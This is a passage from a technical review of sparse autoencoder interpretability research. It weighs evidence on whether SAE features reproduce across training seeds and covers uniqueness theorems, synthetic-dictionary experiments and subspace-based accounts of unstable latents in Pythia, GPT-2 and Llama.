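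The simplest version of the incomplete sample reading can't explain the nine-run result. If each run drew its latents at random from one fixed set, all features would be equally likely to reappear, and the unmatched share would fall to the 1.3 percent calculated above. Wider dictionaries would also cover more of the set and so agree more, but in the experiments they agreed less.

A version with easy and hard features fits the experiment better. Suppose every run finds the same easy features, which make up 38 percent of its latents, and draws the rest from a pool of hard features that each have a 7 percent chance of being found. Two runs would then share about 42 percent of their latents, and with nine runs, about 35 percent of each run's latents would have no match in the other eight, as in the experiment. The pool would have to contain about 290,000 features. With 50 runs, the unmatched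 share would drop to about 2 percent.

These numbers fit only two points on the measured curve. To reproduce its flattening, the hard features would have to range from fairly easy to very hard to find. Still, the example shows that 35 percent after nine runs is compatible with a finite set of true features, and that the constant in the fitted curve may reflect the small number of runs.

### Evidence that separates the two readings

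Synthetic data give the clearest test of whether the data determine a single dictionary, because the experimenter knows the true one. *Beyond SAEs* generated activations in 768 dimensions by adding up about 60 randomly chosen known vectors at a time. With 3,072 true vectors, all equally common, TopK SAEs recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 after matching. With 12,288 true vectors, the average was 0.18, barely above chance. A method that drops the encoder and works out the best activations for each input separately recovered nearly the same true dictionary in every run, even in the settings where SAEs failed, so the data were enough to determine it.

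Across all the methods and settings, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. In these data, seeds disagreed because the methods failed to recover that dictionary, not because several dictionaries were equally good. Disagreement between seeds therefore doesn't by itself imply that there is no true dictionary. The result can't show that Pythia has one, because the experiment built a true dictionary into its data.

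Some features can also be harder to recover than others within a single dataset. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies a related method that learns groups of vectors instead of single vectors. In ten runs on the same synthetic data, which contained all the shapes, the method almost always recovered line segments, spheres, helices and tori, while other shapes "flicker from seed to seed". This seems to largely fit the incomplete sample reading, except that some of the inconsistently recovered shapes were split across several groups instead of being absent.

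Both readings can also be partly right. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary of 100 vectors in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the vectors in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Standard training did not single out that part of the true set, so a model could likewise have true features that an SAE's training objective cannot identify.

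A natural test for real models is to keep adding runs and count the distinct latents found. If there is a finite set of features, the count should eventually stop growing. However, the result would depend on the matching threshold. In a plane, at most seven vectors can all be more than 45.6 degrees from each other, so a count at a cosine threshold of 0.7 would soon stop growing even if every direction were equally good. It would be more informative to check whether latents from many runs form tight clusters, as they should if each run approximates the same features, or spread evenly over a region.

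Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from up to 96 runs and removed near-duplicates. They built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often and trained them briefly. These SAEs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Good reconstruction therefore did not require the rarely found latents, which counts against the idea that each run misses a lot of important information that other runs find. But the brief training made some latents less reproducible, so directions found in few runs may still help reconstruction.

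Stitching could also test single latents. Leask and colleagues used it mainly to compare SAEs of different sizes, but it works equally well for SAEs trained with different seeds. A researcher could add the Supreme Court latent to the second Pythia SAE and measure the error on legal text. If the error falls, the second SAE was missing information that the latent supplies, as the incomplete sample reading predicts. If the error rises, the second SAE probably already covers most of that information with other latents, and the information is divided differently among latents in the two SAEs. The result may vary between unmatched latents.

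## The view that consistent features are attainable and should be required

Early work on SAEs gave some reason to expect that features would return in a new run. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained two one-layer language models with different random seeds, and then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each. Each model has its own coordinates, so the team could not meaningfully compare decoder vectors. Instead, they matched each latent in one SAE to the latent in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. A latent for Arabic script reached 0.91. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, appeared so reliably that the team used its presence as a check on new runs.

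They thought this suggested that features are more than artefacts of the SAE, because one would expect it if models represent a finite set of features. They also conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller SAEs return coarser versions of it. For example, their SAE with 512 latents had one feature for base64, while the one with 4,096 had three.

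This result is mixed evidence that features are reproducible across seeds. Half of the latents had a best correlation below 0.72, and several latents could share the same nearest neighbour. The language models also differed, so a low correlation could mean either that the SAEs had divided the same features differently or that the models had learned different features. Bricken and colleagues mention both possibilities.

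### The case for reporting consistency

By 2025, evidence that features differ between seeds had led many researchers to doubt that a canonical set of features was attainable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that high consistency is attainable and that the field should prioritize it. The version in the 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics makes a weaker recommendation, that researchers report consistency as a standard result alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

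Proponents mainly argue that common uses of SAEs already assume consistency. Labelling thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and the labels carry over to a retrained SAE only if its latents match the old ones. When a group releases an SAE for others to build on, everyone who uses it depends on the accidents of one training run. If the training data is private, outsiders can't check the explanations against it, but seeing a latent recur across runs gives them some assurance that it isn't an accident. Steering a model, removing a bias or making a model forget a topic also requires choosing particular latents. Measuring consistency can also help researchers choose between SAE designs, since two designs with similar reconstruction error can differ widely in how well their runs agree.

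The argument for requiring consistency is stronger for some uses than others. If everyone downloads the same SAE weights, the feature labels stay valid even if another seed would have produced different features. A latent that steers a model successfully still works if no other run finds it. Consistency matters more when someone retrains the SAE, or infers from a latent that the model itself has a certain feature.

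### When sparse data allow only one dictionary

If the distribution of activations is rotationally symmetric, many dictionaries have exactly the same loss. Song and colleagues use a theorem about cases where only one dictionary fits. They treat dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ as the same if $A' = APD$, where $P$ reorders the vectors and $D$ rescales them.

The theorem relies on the spark condition. Call a list of activations $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. A dictionary $A$ satisfies the condition if different $k$-sparse lists always give different results:

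$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f, f'$$

The difference between two $k$-sparse lists has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so the condition is that any $2k$ dictionary vectors are linearly independent. This requires at least $2k$ dimensions, but the dictionary can have far more vectors than dimensions. For example, 16,384 random vectors in 768 dimensions satisfy the condition for $k = 20$, because any 40 of them are almost certain to be linearly independent.

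Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that such a dictionary is unique, up to the order and scale of its vectors, if the data contain enough combinations of them. No other dictionary with the same number of vectors can then reproduce the data exactly using at most $k$ vectors for each data point.

The proof is short for $k = 1$, where the spark condition only requires that the dictionary has no zero vector and no two parallel vectors. Suppose that each of its $m$ vectors appears once in the data, and that another dictionary of $m$ vectors also reproduces each data point as a multiple of one of its vectors. Two data points can't use the same vector, since they would then be parallel. The $m$ data points therefore use all $m$ vectors of the other dictionary, so each of those vectors is a rescaled copy of one of the originals.

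For larger $k$, Hillar and Sommer begin with subspaces. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ vectors from $m$. Suppose the data contain $k\binom{m}{k}$ points for each choice, in general position. The other dictionary also has only $\binom{m}{k}$ possible choices, so at least $k$ of those points must use the same choice of its vectors. These $k$ points are independent and fix a $k$-dimensional subspace, which both dictionaries must therefore share. The subspaces then determine the vectors by their intersections. With $k = 2$, for example, two planes that have one dictionary vector in common meet in a line along that vector. The total number of data points is

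$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

The theorem needs no assumption about the model's true features. If one SAE reproduces the activations exactly and meets the conditions, a second SAE that also reproduces them exactly with at most $k$ latents must have learned the same dictionary.

### Whether real SAEs meet the conditions

TopK SAEs suit this theorem because they never use more than $k$ latents for a token. Song and colleagues also require that reconstruction error be close to zero on data that contain enough combinations, and that the SAE approximately pass a round-trip test. In this test, a researcher decodes chosen latent activations $f$ into an activation vector $Af$ and encodes that vector again. The encoder $E$ should return the original activations, so that $E(Af) = f$.

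Passing the test exactly would guarantee the spark condition. If $Af = Af'$, the encoder receives the same input in both cases and returns the same output, so $f = E(Af) = E(Af') = f'$.

However, an overcomplete TopK SAE can't pass it exactly when $k$ is at least 2. Suppose only latents $i$ and $j$ are active, with decoder vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$, and leave out the decoder bias. If latent $i$ has encoder vector $e_i$ and bias $b_i$, the test requires

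$$\langle e_i,\; f_i d_i + f_j d_j\rangle + b_i = f_i$$

for all positive $f_i$ and $f_j$. This is possible only if $\langle e_i, d_i\rangle = 1$, $\langle e_i, d_j\rangle = 0$ and $b_i = 0$. If it holds for every pair, $W_{enc}W_{dec}$ is an identity matrix with one row per latent. But the rank of that product can't exceed the number of dimensions of the activation vector, which is smaller than the number of latents.

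Approximate reconstruction is more realistic than exact reconstruction. Suppose 20 latents fire equally strongly, their vectors point in random directions in 768 dimensions, and the encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors. Interference from the other 19 would then typically change each latent's activation by about $\sqrt{19/768}$, or 16 percent. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes exact reconstruction. Hillar and Sommer left noisy data to later work, though they cite experiments in which dictionary learning still succeeded with inexact measurements.

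The amount of data is another obstacle. With 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, the number of examples $N$ is more than $10^{133}$. Hillar and Sommer also prove a version for randomly drawn activations, for which about $10^{67}$ examples suffice. Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens. The proofs don't show that so many examples are necessary, and experiments suggest that far fewer may be enough. But nobody can inspect a language model's activations and confirm that they contain the right combinations, because that would require already knowing the features.

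| Requirement | Can a researcher check it on a real model? |
|---|---|
| At most $k$ active latents per token | Yes, TopK ensures it |
| Zero reconstruction error | Yes, by measuring the error, which is not zero in practice |
| Successful round trip | Only approximately, on a sample of latent activations |
| Enough combinations in the data | No |

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the unique dictionary when there is one. The 2025 preprint claimed that TopK SAEs achieve consistency because their training objective directly optimises for the theorem's conditions. The 2026 version claims only that they can achieve it, and treats agreement between SAEs trained on language models as empirical evidence of approximate consistency, not as a consequence of the theorem.

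### Tests with a known dictionary

Song and colleagues tested whether training finds the right dictionary by generating data from a known one, made up of 16 random vectors in eight dimensions. Each of the 50,000 data points was a random combination of three of the vectors. They trained SAEs with 16 latents from five seeds and scored recovery with the PW-MCC formula, using the true dictionary in place of a second run. TopK SAEs with $k = 3$ scored 0.97. The score for standard (ReLU) SAEs rose to 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63.

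The data should have been enough to determine the dictionary. There are 560 ways to choose three vectors from 16, so each combination appeared about 89 times on average, and the random version of the theorem requires only four examples of each. The standard SAE therefore failed because of its training rather than ambiguous data. Its score of 0.63 was little better than chance, since two random dictionaries of 16 vectors in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6 by this measure. The TopK SAE succeeded even though it can't have passed the round-trip test exactly, which suggests that recovery doesn't require an exact pass.

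In this experiment, agreement between seeds closely tracked recovery of the true dictionary, and the two reached similar values. Song and colleagues therefore propose using agreement, measured by PW-MCC, in place of recovery when the true dictionary is unknown. This works less well when the SAE is the wrong size.

Song and colleagues gave one set of SAEs 160 latents for 80 true vectors. Recovery of the true vectors was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The recovery score counts one latent per true vector, while the agreement score counts all 160. Many of the surplus latents were near-copies of the same true vectors. If two runs make extra copies of different vectors, those copies cannot be paired with similar latents in the other run. They call the underlying problem selection ambiguity, because several latents match one true vector about equally well.

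Here the SAEs had found nearly all the true vectors, and much of their disagreement came from spare capacity. Song and colleagues write that low PW-MCC suggests an SAE is unlikely to have converged to a well-defined, true set of features, but this result limits that inference.

With 80 latents for 800 true vectors, both scores were lower, at 0.75 for recovery and 0.60 for agreement. The SAE couldn't represent every vector separately, and different runs approximated them differently. The recovery score is also somewhat inflated here, since even a random latent will have a closer match among 800 true vectors than among the 80 latents of another run.

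Song and colleagues also varied $k$ while keeping the true number of active vectors at eight. Recovery was best at $k = 8$ and fell faster when $k$ was too small than when it was too large. They suggest that researchers who are unsure of the true number set $k$ to about 1.2 to 1.5 times the likely number. But this test used 40 vectors in only eight dimensions, where almost any eight of them can reproduce any activation exactly. The spark condition fails there, so the theorem can't explain the peak, and the test is worth repeating in more dimensions before relying on the advice.

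### Why rare features agree least

Some words and subjects are far more common than others, and a small SAE cannot represent them all. A latent for a common feature lowers the training loss on many more tokens than a latent for a rare one, so training tends to give common features more of the dictionary.

Song and colleagues simulated this by dividing 800 true vectors into ten groups of 80. They made the group of rank $i$ appear with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$, so that the most common group appeared ten times as often as the rarest. After training SAEs with only 80 latents, they counted how many latents matched vectors in each group. The number was roughly

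$$D_i \approx 80\cdot\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34$$

Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, the common groups get more than their proportional share. The formula gives about 36 latents to the most common group and fewer than two to the rarest, a ratio of about 22 to 1. Two latents can't represent 80 vectors separately. The starting weights can easily affect which of the vectors they resemble, or how they blend several of them.

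In a larger simulation with 400,000 true vectors, latents that fired more often also agreed more between runs. This relationship was weak for SAEs with 80 or 160 latents, which could represent few features of any kind, and stronger for those with 1,000 or 10,000. Rarity therefore seems to matter most when an SAE has enough latents for common features but not for rare ones.

### Agreement on language models

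In their main test on a real model, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, using three seeds for each setting. Of the seven SAE types they compared, TopK SAEs agreed most closely across seeds, with a PW-MCC of 0.82 at $k = 20$. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents reached 0.79 at $k = 80$, averaged over two seeds.

These are best-case figures, because for each type the authors report the setting with the highest PW-MCC. They are reasonable evidence that such agreement is attainable, but the SAEs that other researchers use may agree less. The authors recommend choosing $k$ by finding the peak in PW-MCC, but for Pythia the best value was also the smallest they tried, so the peak could lie below 20.

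A PW-MCC of 0.82 doesn't necessarily contradict the 42 percent overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because the PW-MCC is an average and the overlap is the share of latents above a threshold. Paulo and Belrose also trained dictionaries twice as large, on the output of an MLP rather than a whole layer. Still, 83 percent of the pairs that Song and colleagues matched had a cosine similarity of at least 0.58, so the high average doesn't come from a small group of near-perfect matches.

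The similarity of matched latents rose with how often they fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation | Pairs of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 33 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 3,548 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 10,013 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2,542 |
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 127 |

At these rates, the rarest latents would have fired between about 50 and 1,200 times in 500 million tokens, which leaves little data for learning them. The 33 most consistent latents fired on between 3 and 59 percent of all tokens, so they probably represent something very general. The standard deviations are large and many rare latents did recur, so frequency alone is a poor predictor of whether a given latent will recur. Paulo and Belrose similarly found that some unmatched latents fire more often than latents that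 appeared in every run.

Song and colleagues' measure of frequency may slightly exaggerate the trend, because they assign each pair the lower of its two firing rates. If the matching procedure pairs a common latent with an unrelated rare one, the pair counts as rare and lowers the average similarity for rare latents.

Latents with similar vectors also tended to get similar explanations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 explained each latent using the ten passages on which the latent fired most strongly, and also rated how alike the explanations in each pair were. Across five groups of pairs ordered by vector similarity, the average rating rose from 1.71 out of 10 in the least similar group to 8.28 in the most similar. In the most similar group, both latents in one pair responded to the word "births" in Wikipedia category names, and the pair got a 10. In the least similar group, a latent for mathematical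 markup was paired with one for the start of code blocks, and the pair got a 2.

One exception was a pair of latents for the word "yellow", which GPT-4.1 rated 9 even though their cosine similarity was between 0.34 and 0.58. A study that required a cosine of 0.7 would have counted both as unmatched. But descriptions based only on the strongest activations can make two latents look more alike than they are, because the latents may differ on the many tokens where they fire weakly.

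### Objections and replies

The most practical objection to measuring consistency is that it requires training the same SAE at least twice. Song and colleagues reply that two or three runs give a stable estimate, and each of their runs took less than two days on one GPU. They expect people who design, benchmark or release SAEs to make this check. They say that someone who studies a single question with an established design may do better to use the compute for longer training, but should then mention the missing check as a limitation. That division seems fair, because an extra run is easier to justify when hundreds of people will use the result.

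A high score can also mislead, because consistent latents need not be faithful to the model. For example, if every run used the same fixed set of random decoder vectors and trained only the encoder, PW-MCC would be 1, although the dictionary would contain nothing learned from the model. Reporting reconstruction quality as well would expose the worst cases, but not a dictionary that reconstructs well with vectors the model doesn't use. Song and colleagues agree that consistent latents can be unfaithful, and want separate tests of faithfulness.

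Rewarding consistency may also favour common concepts over rare ones that matter more. Song and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and say researchers might overlook, for example, minority groups, languages with little training text and infrequent behaviours. They recommend reporting agreement separately for latents of different frequencies, and call for SAEs that preserve rare features better. The breakdown is necessary because the rarest latents barely affect the average. If the 127 pairs in the lowest row of the table had no similarity, PW-MCC would fall by only 0.004. A researcher who chose between SAEs by PW-MCC alone could therefore lose all of these latents without noticing.

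Others doubt that consistency is needed for interpretability to be useful. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activations, and some researchers worry that a focus on stability would discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept that a latent from a single run can be a good starting point, but they want evidence that it is stable when someone uses it to support a causal claim or to verify that a model is safe. They also argue that a practical decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. Their position addresses the worry about exploration, but several decompositions could still be equally good, because average agreement of 0.80 leaves some latents without a counterpart.

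A related objection is that researchers ultimately care about circuits, the larger mechanisms that features form, and not about individual features. Song and colleagues reply that a circuit is hard to validate if its parts change from run to run. This is a serious problem for a circuit diagram that names particular latents, but less serious if different runs divide the same information among different latents, since the mechanism may then be the same even though the diagrams differ.

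## The view that subspaces reproduce where single latents do not

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that when a latent does not reappear in a new SAE, that SAE has often covered the same region of activation space with other vectors. In those cases the region is reproducible, even if no single vector in it is.

### What returned in 96 runs

The study's main evidence comes from 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2's layer 7 activations, with the same billion tokens of web text and only the starting weights changed. About 52 percent of the 16,384 latents were stable (matched in at least 95 percent of the other runs) and about 10 percent were unstable (matched in at most 5 percent). The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so the remaining 38 percent must average about 0.6, although some only just miss the stable cut-off. Most of the study's comparisons leave out this middle group. The proportions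 also vary by layer, with the unstable share falling from 22 percent at layer 4 to 3 percent at layer 10.

Unstable latents tend to respond to substrings, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical categories. Gerasimov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open language model, explain the latents, and analysed the explanations with detection scores above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 32.0 percent of those for stable ones. One unstable latent fired on words that begin with "Tor" and another on words that contain "cran", such as "cranberries". Stable latents included one for expressions of purpose such as "so as to" and one for reflexive pronouns. Given only the text of 100 explanations, GPT-5 sorted them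 into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

There are many ways to group words by spelling, and often no strong reason to prefer one, which may be why different runs find different groups. This division has exceptions. Some stable latents respond to a single word, such as "firm", and some unstable ones respond to surnames.

### How much the unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues measured each group's importance by masking some of its latents, which means setting their activations to zero before decoding. For each $N$, they masked either $N$ random stable latents or $4N$ random unstable ones, and repeated the draw ten times. They masked more unstable latents because these fire less often, on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. The $4N$ unstable latents still fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the $N$ stable ones, so a low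 firing rate can't explain a smaller effect from masking them.

If $\hat{h}^{(-M)}$ is the reconstruction without the masked set $M$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, the explained variance is

$$EV(M) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h - \hat{h}^{(-M)}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

They also replaced the real activation in GPT-2 with the masked reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Masking the unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly and increased the prediction loss modestly. Masking a quarter as many stable latents worsened both measures much more.

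This is good evidence that unstable latents matter little on average, but it doesn't show that each of them is unimportant. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million, when the model is about to help with a dangerous request. If removing it raised the loss on that token by 1, a large change, the average loss would rise by only 0.000001, which is too little for the masking test to detect. Rare latents are also less likely to reappear when training is repeated, so a latent for a rare but safety-relevant behaviour could easily be in the unstable group.

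### Whether the unstable latents share a region

To compare the regions that the two groups cover, Gerasimov and colleagues put each group's decoder vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_i$. These measure how far the vectors extend along each of the matrix's main directions. The effective rank summarises them as a number of dimensions:

$$ER = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

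If $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $r$. For sets with equal numbers of latents, the effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 0.80 to 0.81 for stable ones. The unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller region, but its effective rank is still about 450 to 500.

They then tested whether the region is the same in different runs. Let $P_a(r)$ be the projection onto the $r$ main directions of the unstable latents in run $a$, and let $X_s$ contain the unstable decoder vectors of run $s$. The share of run $s$ that run $a$'s directions explain is

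$$EV_{a \to s}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

Every decoder vector has length one, so this is the average share of each vector's squared length that lies in run $a$'s subspace. The main directions from one run accurately approximated the unstable latents of the other runs.

A high share is weaker evidence when $r$ is large, because a random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would contain, on average, 59 percent of a vector's squared length. The roughly 1,600 unstable latents of one run probably span the whole activation space, so a claim that their full span reproduces would be trivial.

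In a second, more specific test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors, then applied it to another run, where it did almost as well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct, levelled off at 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cut-off for instability. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. So unstable latents tend to lie on one side of a boundary that is in nearly the same place in every run. This doesn't show that they represent the same information in each run.

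### What the synthetic plane explains

Gerasimov and colleagues used their synthetic dictionary, in which 20 of the 100 vectors lie in one plane, to show how a region could return without its vectors. Each data point is the sum of eight vectors chosen at random, so it includes 1.6 vectors from the plane on average. These add up to a single point in the plane, which many other pairs of vectors in the plane could also produce. The spark condition from Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem fails here because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. Unsurprisingly, then, latents for the plane returned only about a quarter of the time.

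The latents for the plane had a lower effective rank than the others, and their subspaces were clearly more similar across runs than a random baseline. This supports a shared region, but rotation within the plane alone can't explain why so few latents returned. With four evenly spaced vectors in a plane, every direction is within 45 degrees of one of them, so every latent in the plane would pass the 0.7 threshold and count as returned. With 20 random directions, more than 99 percent would pass. A rate of 25 percent suggests either that each run placed very few latents in the plane or that many of the latents tilted well out of it.

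The same reasoning applies to GPT-2. If 1,600 latents pointed in random directions within a region of about 25 dimensions, a given latent would have only a 5 percent chance of a match in another run. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues measured has far more dimensions, so different choices of vectors within it could produce as much instability as they found. But a plane is a poor picture of such a region, because if two runs both filled a plane with vectors, nearly every vector would have a match.

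The individual vectors in the synthetic plane were not entirely lost, either. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent fired, and added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error:

$$h - \hat{h} + z_j d_j$$

If the SAE has reconstructed everything else correctly, the remainder is one true vector from the plane. Clustering these remainders gave vectors substantially closer to the true ones than the SAE's latents were. The method requires knowing how many vectors to look for, and retraining the encoder around the new vectors didn't improve explained variance. Still, the data contained more reproducible detail than the subspace alone, and the SAE's training failed to find it.

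Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic model shows only that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, not that it produces all the unstable latents in real models. A latent for a rare feature might also fail to reappear in a new run because the SAE was trained on too few examples of the feature. In that case, the new SAE might not represent the information at all.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

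A language model might have shared regions because some of its concepts don't fit on a single line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts that varied one concept at a time. The activations for days of the week lay roughly on a circle, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests the model uses these shapes.

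One number, the angle, is enough to give a position on a circle, but the circle itself takes up two dimensions. The paper distinguishes several ways in which an SAE could represent such a shape:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the dimensions that contain the shape, and the same group represents every point on it.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the shape, and different parts activate almost entirely different latents.
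- In dilution, many latents with overlapping parts fire together, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

The SAEs trained on Llama were closest to dilution. Allowing more latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape, well beyond the number of dimensions that contained it. Some latents fired on calendar years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

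Several sets of latents may describe such a shape equally well, but whether they would count as different under the 0.7 threshold depends on how the latents are arranged. Suppose seven latents divide the circle of weekdays evenly, about 51 degrees apart. Each of them is within 26 degrees of a latent from a second run, however far that run rotates the set, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.90. Evenly spaced latents would therefore look stable. Dilution allows more disagreement between runs, because overlapping latents can also mix in directions from other concepts.

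The paper also compares different SAE types by optimal transport, which can match one latent to several partners. The SAEs' decoder vectors aligned only weakly, but their activations on a single shape agreed strongly. The paper concludes that the geometry is preserved even though the latents aren't. This is encouraging for the subspace view, but the SAEs differed in type, not only in seed. The agreement is also partly guaranteed, since an SAE that reconstructs a circle well must preserve the circle somewhere in its latent activations.

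Finding such a region requires working out which latents belong to it. In a small test with three concepts and three latents for each, decoder similarity failed to group the latents correctly, while measures of which latents fire together worked much better. Comparing directions alone may therefore miss the region that a set of latents describes.

### Feature spaces in different models

Similar arrangements of latents in SAEs trained on different language models could support a broader version of the view. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested for this similarity by pairing latents whose activations correlated most strongly on the same text. The study removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs that shared no keyword among the tokens on which each latent fired most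 strongly, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. About 20 percent of pairs typically remained.

They then compared the arrangement of the paired decoder vectors in two ways. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the linear combinations of the two sets of coordinates that correlate most strongly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether latents that are far apart in one SAE are also far apart in the other. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly shuffled pairs. RSA gave only 0.195, although shuffled pairs scored close to zero. Some groups of related latents agreed more closely. For 24 pairs of emotion latents in two Pythia models, SVCCA gave 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

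These results show that latents with a good counterpart keep some of their relationships to one another. The filters removed most latents without a good counterpart before the comparison, so the results don't show what happened to those latents.

Lan and colleagues also ran a more direct test, comparing SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. On Pythia-70m, SVCCA averaged only 0.376 between runs at the same layer. Those SAEs had trained on just 100 million tokens, and only a few percent of pairs survived the filters, so the low score may reflect poor training. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, SVCCA reached 0.94, but the paired latents already had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The subspaces did not agree closely while the individual latents disagreed in either case.

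### Why latents in crowded regions return more often

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours returned more often across runs than isolated ones. The opposite might be expected if latents disappear because runs can choose different vectors in the same region. Lim and colleagues had expected it too, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas vectors in a crowded region would be free to rotate.

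They trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, with the same data order and $k = 64$. For each latent, they measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. They also computed five other statistics from that one run, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the latent had a match in both of the other runs or in neither. They left out latents that had a match in only one other run or fired fewer than 100 times on about 1.3 million test tokens.

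With all six statistics, the classifier's AUROC was 0.869, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Firing frequency alone gave 0.610.

| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average activation when firing | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
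| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Crowding was the best single predictor, but contribution to reconstruction was nearly as good. This fits the masking test, in which stable latents mattered more for reconstruction. Removing contribution from the classifier made little difference because the other statistics contained most of the same information.

Crowding and stability are both defined using decoder similarity, so crowding might predict stability for purely geometric reasons. Lim and colleagues tested this with their randomly rotated dictionaries. No latent reached the 0.7 threshold after rotation, so they labelled the latents with the closest matches as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these artificial labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501. Crowding also predicted actual stability about as well when they compared latents with similar firing frequencies.

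A crowded latent could still have matched the wrong neighbour in the other run, so they also compared activations. The median correlation between a latent's activations and its match's was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. When they also required an activation correlation of at least 0.5 with the match in both other runs to count a latent as stable, the AUROC was 0.872. Judging by when they fire, crowded latents therefore seem to be the same in each run. Whether they have the same effect on the model is untested.

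The classifier could be useful to someone who can do only one training run. When trained on Pythia-70m, it reached an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160m, close to the 0.852 of a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range, which raised the score to 0.772. It also transferred poorly from SAEs trained on 50 million tokens to those trained on a billion, scoring 0.697. These scores are high enough to help a researcher choose which latents to check first, but not to establish that a particular latent is reproducible.

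### Whether the two results conflict

Lim and colleagues use their activation test to argue against the subspace account. They reason that if a shared region explained why crowded latents find matches, a match could be any nearby direction and would not need to fire on the same tokens. The test resolves this concern for latents that returned, but it has little bearing on Gerasimov and colleagues' main claim, which is about latents that did not return.

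The two geometric findings can also both be true, because crowding depends on a latent's nearest neighbours, while effective rank describes the whole set. Stable latents could form many tight clusters spread across most of the activation space, making them crowded but high in effective rank. Unstable latents could be far from one another in a somewhat smaller space. Confining them to 450 dimensions would hardly crowd them, since 1,600 random vectors would have an average cosine similarity to their ten nearest neighbours of about 0.13 in 450 dimensions, compared with 0.10 in 768.

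Lim and colleagues' result does count against the narrower view that most unstable latents come from small, densely filled regions like the synthetic plane. Latents in such regions would have close neighbours, but crowded latents were more stable on every model for which Lim and colleagues report the statistic separately. On GPT-2 at layer 6, next to the layer that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, crowding was again the best single predictor of stability, with an AUROC of 0.698. The unstable latents there are more likely to be isolated vectors in a large region, and some may not correspond to anything that another run represents.

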